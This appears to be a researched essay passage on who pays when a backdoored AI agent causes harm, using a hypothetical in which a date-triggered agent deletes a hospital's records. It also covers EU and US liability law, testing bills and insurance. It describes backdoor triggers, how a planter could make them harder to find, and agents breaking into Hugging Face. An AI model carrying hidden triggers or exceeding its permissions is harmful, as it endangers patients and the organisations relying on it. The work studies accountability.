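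A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts consider the public's expectations, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after sale. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe product safe. An agent that deletes a hospital's records on a certain date would almost certainly be defective. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. This could greatly help other victims of defective software, who would only need to show that their file had the same hash.

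| Party | Likely position under the Directive | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Planter | A manufacturer of the altered model, if they supplied it commercially | Whether a free upload was part of any business |
| Original developer | Probably not liable | Whether its licence authorised the alteration |
| Host | At most a distributor, liable if it can't identify its supplier or a responsible EU company within a month | Whether free hosting is commercial supply |
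| Software firm | Liable as the agent's manufacturer | Whether anyone could have discovered the defect |
| Hospital | Not liable, unless it built or substantially modified the agent | Its duties under national medical law |

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and placing it in an open repository does not count as marketing it. A person who plants a backdoor in a model and gives the model away may therefore fall outside the Directive, though other laws still apply. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product, however, is liable for defects in that software.

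A company that releases free weights to attract customers for its paid services is in a different position from a hobbyist, because the definition of market supply includes products given away in the course of business. Kociok (2026), in *New German Product Liability Regime*, explains that the German draft law treated software offered in exchange for personal data as commercial, so the exclusion covers only non-commercial supply. Many open-weight models may also not fit the recitals' description of open-source software, which refers to openly shared source code and freedom to modify and redistribute it.

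Under Article 4, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence expressly allows anyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer would be responsible for changes made by whoever planted the backdoor. The developer can argue that a general permission to modify the model is not approval of this particular change. A recital supports that argument by saying that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making it technically possible to add a component. The developer's reading seems better, because the literal one would make it responsible for changes by anyone who downloads the model, but a claimant could still sue on the literal reading.

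Crimes by third parties don't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity weakness. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce compensation, but the hospital's failure to keep backups is not the patient's fault. The software firm would have to pay her in full, regardless of any limit in its contracts, and could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

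Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain losses. The patient can recover her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. An insurer that paid for her treatment may be able to take over her claim. The hospital cannot claim for its own losses because it is an organisation, its records are professional data, and the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. It has to rely on its contract or national fault-based law instead. The EU has not harmonised fault rules for AI, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

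The Directive's time limits could also bar the patient's claim if the backdoor activates late. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. But her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, extended to 25 years only for injuries that take a long time to appear. Victims of a backdoor set to activate in the eleventh year would therefore have no claim under the Directive, unless someone had substantially modified the product in the meantime.

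### Evidence and presumptions in European courts

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but she doesn't have the weights, the logs or the training data. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents that it has to create by compiling information it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

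If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the firm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Deleting all of a hospital's files while looking for duplicates seems comparable. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

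Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a hospital employee gave the delete command.

Germany has gone further than the Directive on disclosure. Its new law also lets courts order third parties to produce evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A German court could therefore order the host to produce the planter's account records even if the patient had sued only the software firm. An independent expert can examine source code or training data, and the other side gets access through its lawyers. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, as the original developer might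 well do, and their refusal does not create a presumption against the defendant.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In June, only Hungary had adopted a law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 others as having started, and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October.

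A country's delay in adopting the new Directive would matter to the patient because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. That country's courts would have to interpret its old law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allowed. If the wording didn't allow it, she might have a claim against the state for adopting the rules late.

National laws will also differ a little, although the Directive is meant to provide the same protection everywhere. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of technical difficulty, which should make proof easier there. Italy has separate AI rules, in force since 30 September. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes disclosure and a rebuttable presumption of causation for anyone harmed by an AI system, which might help the hospital too. Italy also made it a crime to unlawfully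 alter a high-risk AI system in a way that endangers life, so the planter could be guilty if the records agent counted as high-risk.

Britain still applies its version of the 1985 rules. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, and it expects to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Could the firm argue that nobody could have found the trigger?

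A software firm's main defence in Europe is Article 11(1)(e), which exempts it from liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the firm's own ignorance is irrelevant.

The firm would have some good evidence, because no published method reliably finds unknown triggers in large language models, and the undetectability theorems rule out an efficient test for some other kinds of model. An expert could truthfully testify that the firm might have run every published scanner and still found nothing.

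The patient would reply that this trigger was a date, one of the easiest kinds to look for. A tester could put the agent in a simulated hospital and move the clock forward. Running 20 tasks on each of the roughly 3,650 dates in ten years would take about 73,000 runs, which is realistic given that CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to DeepSeek-R1. "Sleeper Agents" had made date triggers well known three years before the firm sold its product. Whoever planted the backdoor could have made the search much harder by requiring a second condition, such as the name of one hospital's software.

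Courts have faced a similar problem with physical products under the 1985 directive. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 1995 that a mineral-water company could not use the defence after a bottle exploded because of a fine crack. The company knew that bottles could have such cracks, even if no inspection could find them all. The English High Court ruled similarly in 2001 on blood infected with hepatitis C, because the suppliers knew about the risk before they could test for it. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for HIV-infected blood that the available tests could not identify.

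The German and English approach would be bad for the software firm. By 2027 everyone in the industry knows that a downloaded model may contain a backdoor, so only the backdoor in this copy was unknown. The firm would prefer the Amsterdam approach, and it can point out that the defence would mean very little if general awareness of a danger were always enough to defeat it. The Directive requires that the "defectiveness" could not be discovered, and that word could refer to either the general danger or the individual fault.

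The patient also has a simpler answer. She can argue that the defect was the agent's ability to erase a hospital's records without human approval, which made it unsafe whatever caused the erasure. The firm knew about that permission because it had granted it, and needed no advance in backdoor detection to discover the problem.

The defence may weaken further over time. It depends on what was known when the product went on the market or while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and a firm that can send updates keeps control. If someone published a better scanner in March 2027, the patient would argue that the firm should have used it before June. The firm would answer that the word "or" in the defence lets it rely on the state of knowledge in January. The recital mentions only the period of control, which supports the patient.

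The defence would therefore probably fail in this case. It would be more plausible if whoever planted the backdoor had used a long random phrase, and if the agent had no more permissions than it needed. Even then, whether the defence was available would depend on the country. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and countries may keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries may also introduce new exclusions for particular types of product, and a government could justify one for medical AI on public health grounds.

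American law has no single rule on whether sellers are liable for flaws they could not have discovered. Inability to discover a flaw is usually no defence to a manufacturing-defect claim, because the seller's care is irrelevant. It matters much more in negligence claims and in claims about design or missing warnings, where most states consider what a company could have known when it sold the product. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on whether the court treats a backdoor as a manufacturing, design or warning defect.

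### If nobody planted the behaviour

Suppose instead that there was no saboteur, and the agent deleted the records because of a flaw that arose in the developer's own training. Nobody intended the damage, so a prosecutor would face the same problem with intent as in the Hugging Face incident. The companies could no longer argue that a criminal broke the chain of causation.

The original developer becomes a much more likely defendant. The flaw was in the model at release, so the developer can't blame a later change. According to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. If the developer supplied the model commercially, the patient could claim the full amount from either the developer or the software firm. If a fine-tuner introduced the flaw by accident, they could be liable as a manufacturer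 instead, but again only if they supplied the model commercially.

The undiscoverable-defect defence also applies differently to accidental triggers, because ordinary sampling is better at finding them. If the flaw appeared in one out of every 1,000 realistic tasks, a few thousand tests would probably have revealed it, and the defence should fail. If it appeared once in ten million tasks, the patient would find it much harder to argue that it was discoverable.

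Accidental behaviours are often weaker than planted ones, which makes causation harder to prove. For the SilentCall agents, the causation formula gives a probability of over 99% that the trigger caused any particular malicious command. For a piece of vulnerable code from DeepSeek-R1, CrowdStrike's rates with and without the Tibet prompt give only

(27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 30%

A company that lost money through one such piece of code could not show that the mention of Tibet probably caused the vulnerability, because the code would more likely than not have been vulnerable anyway. It would do better to argue that a coding model is defective if it writes vulnerable code 19% of the time even without a trigger.

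## Proposals to change who pays, and insurance

Under existing law, the outcome of a backdoor case could depend on where the victim lives, whether a court treats the model as a product, and whether the responsible company can pay. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed clearer rules. One way to judge these proposals is by whether they make the party best able to find a hidden trigger pay for the harm it causes, since that party would then have a financial reason to look for it.

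If an outsider poisoned the pre-training data, the developer has the best chance of finding the trigger because it holds the data. But if a fine-tuner planted a backdoor in a copy of an open-weight model, as in the hospital case, the original developer may never have seen that copy. The software firm that chose the copy could have compared it with the original or used a different model.

| Rule | Who pays if a stranger poisoned the developer's data | Who pays if a fine-tuner planted the backdoor in a copy |
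|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer, which holds the data | The fine-tuner, if anyone can find them, or the firm that built a product on the copy |
| No-fault liability for the deployer | The developer if it runs the model itself; otherwise a company that can't see the data | The company running the copy, which could have checked it |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | The developer, if a smaller harm reveals the danger first | The company held responsible for that smaller harm |
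| Negligence tied to a testing standard | The victim, if the developer met the standard | The victim, if the software firm met the standard |
| Legal protection after an approved audit | The victim, if the audit missed the trigger | The victim, if the audit missed the trigger |

### Paying regardless of fault

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability, under which AI developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care, because they currently create risks for other people without bearing the full cost. He also argues that negligence law encourages only well-established safety practices. For backdoors, that would mean running existing scanners, and a developer that did so and found nothing would not be liable. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent a better scanner.

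In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) replies that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many victims already have insurance, such as health cover, and would pay for duplicate cover through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $10 of injuries per customer each year but added $15 to the price for duplicate cover, customers would be worse off. The objection is stronger for medical bills than for lost earnings or destroyed data, which many victims have not insured.

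*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes making whoever runs a model liable for its actions. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even on Google's hardware, and Google would be liable for the Chinese model Kimi if Google ran a copy. The cost would fall on the developer for closed models and on the company running the model for open-weight ones. That company controls the model's permissions but can't check how the developer trained it.

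The post proposes applying the same rule to criminal liability and, when a crime requires intent, considering whether the AI had it. One commenter objected that although a dog's owner should pay for a bite, the law shouldn't treat the owner as having deliberately bitten someone. The objection seems right for backdoors, since the company running the model may be a victim of the sabotage.

Another commenter made a better case for ignoring fault, at least in civil claims. Under negligence law, a company that investigates a risk creates evidence that it knew of the risk, so a developer that scanned a model and got an uncertain alarm might later regret the scan. If the developer has to pay whether or not it was at fault, scanning does not add to its liability.

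### Punitive damages after a near miss

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil would make companies pay for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, through punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

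0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each victim would receive another $20 million. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. The limit on the size of awards is harder to change. In his example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few awards of ten times or more. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because they make them before any system has failed.

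Weil's scheme depends on a smaller incident happening first. If thieves used a backdoor to steal $10 million from one bank, a court might see that the same trigger could have worked at thousands of others. But an attacker planning a single large attack would have good reason not to use the trigger before then. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly when such warnings are unlikely. He also thinks AI companies may be unable to defend themselves against hackers working for a state, in which case making them pay would not prevent the attack.

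### Negligence tied to a testing standard

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Under a negligence rule tied to a standard, a developer would know in advance which tests it had to run and be liable if it skipped them.

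US senators discussed a version of this in September 2026. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). An earlier Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, says part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

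Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If Congress adopted one of the written standards described in the provenance section as the legal test, a developer could comply without searching for hidden triggers, and the victim would bear the loss.

In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. A developer could therefore be liable for a backdoored agent without knowing about the trigger, because knowing that the agent could hack would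 meet the knowledge requirement.

### The AI LEAD Act and other liability bills

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, is the proposal closest to making strict liability for developers federal law. It would make developers liable for any AI system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they supplied it, even if they had taken "all possible care". A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have found a backdoor's trigger.

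Several other provisions would help victims of hidden behaviours:

- The "design" of a system includes its training data and any unexpected behaviours, so a claimant could challenge the choice of data that turned out to contain poison.
- A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of the specific fault.
- Claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive, the bill has no ten-year cut-off, so a backdoor that activated in the eleventh year would still be covered.
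- Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

In the hospital case, the software firm would probably count as the agent's developer and have to pay the patient. If the firm were bankrupt, the bill would let her claim instead from a "deployer", which it defines to include anyone who uses the system. That deployer could be the hospital, which had almost no chance of finding the trigger. The hospital could then seek repayment from the firm, but the firm would have no money. It is also unclear whether the hospital could sue for its own $4 million loss, because the bill counts financial loss as harm but allows only individuals and government lawyers to sue.

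The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. In August 2026, PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed three cosponsors and no recorded votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as draft legislation.

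Hawley also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* with Senator Richard Blumenthal. The bill deals with testing and would not give victims any new right to sue. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over weights and training data, which is far more access than CAISI is known to have had to American models. The programme would estimate the likelihood of "scheming behavior", which includes a system hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Anyone who released a model without complying, including an open-weight one, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

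The testing bill does not mention planted backdoors, but access to training data and weights would give the government a much better chance of finding them. Victims might not benefit directly, because the programme would give its reports to the companies and its tests could be classified. In June 2026, Legisletter's page on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 showed no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027.

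The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and that the AI's output had caused the damage, a court could presume that the breach had led to that output. Organisations could also have used this rule, so it might have helped the hospital. But a developer that had met all its duties and still missed the backdoor would not have been liable.

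### California's SB 813

The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers legal protection after an audit. A private organisation approved by the state attorney general could have certified an AI model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct.

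The best argument for this trade is that developers would have to show "heightened care" to earn the protection. The certifier would also have a reason to be strict, because the attorney general could revoke its approval if a model it certified caused significant harm. But the patient in the hospital case would recover nothing from a certified software firm if the certifier had missed the trigger, and the firm would have less reason to keep looking for triggers. The committee's analysis similarly objected that immunity in general discourages care and forces injured people to absorb the losses. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

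Legislators then weakened the protection. By May 2025, a court would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the claimant could have rebutted that, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In July 2026, an Assembly committee proposed the wording that survived, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

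The California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives no immunity from lawsuits. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A software firm could show a jury a good audit as evidence of care, but a patient suing the firm could use the same report against it if the report showed that nobody had looked for backdoors. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

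The audits are voluntary and examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without searching for a backdoor trigger. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors.

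### A firm with less to lose than the harm it could cause

A liability rule has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a test costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $500 million harm from 1.0% to 0.4%. The expected saving is

(0.010 − 0.004) × $500 million = $3 million

so the test is worth running. But a firm with only $100 million can lose no more than that, however large the damages. Its own expected saving is

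(0.010 − 0.004) × $100 million = $0.6 million

and it does not test. It would need at least $333 million in assets before the test paid for itself. Higher damages would not help, because the firm already can't pay the ordinary ones. A commenter on the no-fault proposal pointed out that a company could deliberately create this problem by running a dangerous model through a subsidiary with few assets.

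Compulsory insurance could change the firm's decision. Suppose the law required $500 million of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $5 million without the test and $2 million with it. Spending $2 million on the test would therefore save the firm $3 million in premiums. Weil proposes such a requirement, with more cover required for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, a developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

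The requirement would fail if the compulsory cover were too small. With $50 million of cover plus $100 million of its own money, the firm would have $150 million at stake, and the test would save it only $0.9 million, less than the test costs. The firm would need about $233 million of cover to make the test worthwhile.

Insurance would also fail to encourage testing if the insurer could not tell whether the test worked. If it charged $5 million whether or not the firm tested, the fully insured firm would gain nothing by testing and would have less reason to test than without insurance. Fire insurers can learn from past claims which precautions prevent fires, but there are no comparable records for backdoors. An insurer would have to rely on blind trials with planted backdoors, and published trials cover few kinds of trigger and mostly small models.

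An insurer also depends on its customers not all suffering losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 tested firms, each with a 0.4% chance of causing a $500 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, it can expect about four, costing $2 billion in total. If all the firms use the same base model and one backdoor would affect them all, the expected cost is still $2 billion, but the insurer faces a 0.4% chance of losing $500 billion at once. The insurer itself would then have too few assets to pay, and victims would go uncompensated without a government guarantee.

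### What contracts and insurers cover now

Developers' contracts leave most of this risk with their customers. In their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend customers against claims that the services infringe copyright or similar rights. They make no comparable promise about hidden behaviours, and generally cap other liability at about a year's fees. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, excludes all warranties and liability. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable contractual limits on liability unenforceable.

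A company's ordinary insurance may not cover the loss either. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. If the software firm's policy included this exclusion, the insurer would probably refuse to pay for the patient's injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

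The hospital might claim for its lost data under a cyber policy. But since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A backdoor planted by a hostile state and activated in hundreds of hospitals at once could fall within that exclusion.

A few specialist insurers cover AI failures but require testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires independent testing. Armilla, which works with Lloyd's underwriters, assesses a model before insuring it against performing worse than expected. The buyer in the worked example likewise pays for a test to get cover.

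As with CAISI's hijacking tests, an agent could pass these assessments and still contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so a buyer would want to know whether the policy covers backdoors that were already in the model when cover began, and whether it matters who planted them. Insurers generally won't pay for damage that the insured company caused on purpose, so they would probably refuse a claim over a backdoor that the company's chief executive ordered.

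### The objection from open-weight developers

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, Meta and other opponents argued that liability would discourage developers from releasing open weights. A developer can't see who runs a downloaded model or recall the copies. Each free download adds to its possible liability but brings in no direct revenue to pay for insurance.

A liability rule can separate defects in the original model from those that someone added later. The AI LEAD Act tries to do this by exempting developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But its definition covers only changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, so open licences, which give general permission to modify a model, cause the same difficulty as under the EU's Product Liability Directive. The bill would be better if it stated that such permission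 does not make a developer responsible for every modification.

After an incident, investigators who know the trigger may find it fairly easy to tell whether a backdoor was in the model at release or added later. They can try the trigger on the developer's signed original. If it works there, the backdoor was present at release, and if it works only on the modified copy, a later party probably added it. Signing a release would therefore protect an honest developer in court as well as its users.

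This does not fully answer the objection. A university laboratory could unknowingly release a model trained on poisoned web pages, and strict liability could bankrupt it for a trigger that nobody knew how to find. The EU avoids this by exempting free software supplied outside a commercial activity but holding companies liable if they build it into their products. That seems the better compromise, because a company selling a product can restrict what the model does and include the cost of insurance in its price. Some businesses might then pay for a closed model so that its developer takes the risk, as noted in the discussion of the no-fault post. This would reduce demand for free models, but their developers could still release them.

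Weil would go further than this compromise. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open-weight models to build a biological weapon. He also argues that liability can't cover some indirect effects of open release, such as helping rival laboratories catch up and pushing their competitors to take less care. He says governments may need to regulate open release directly.
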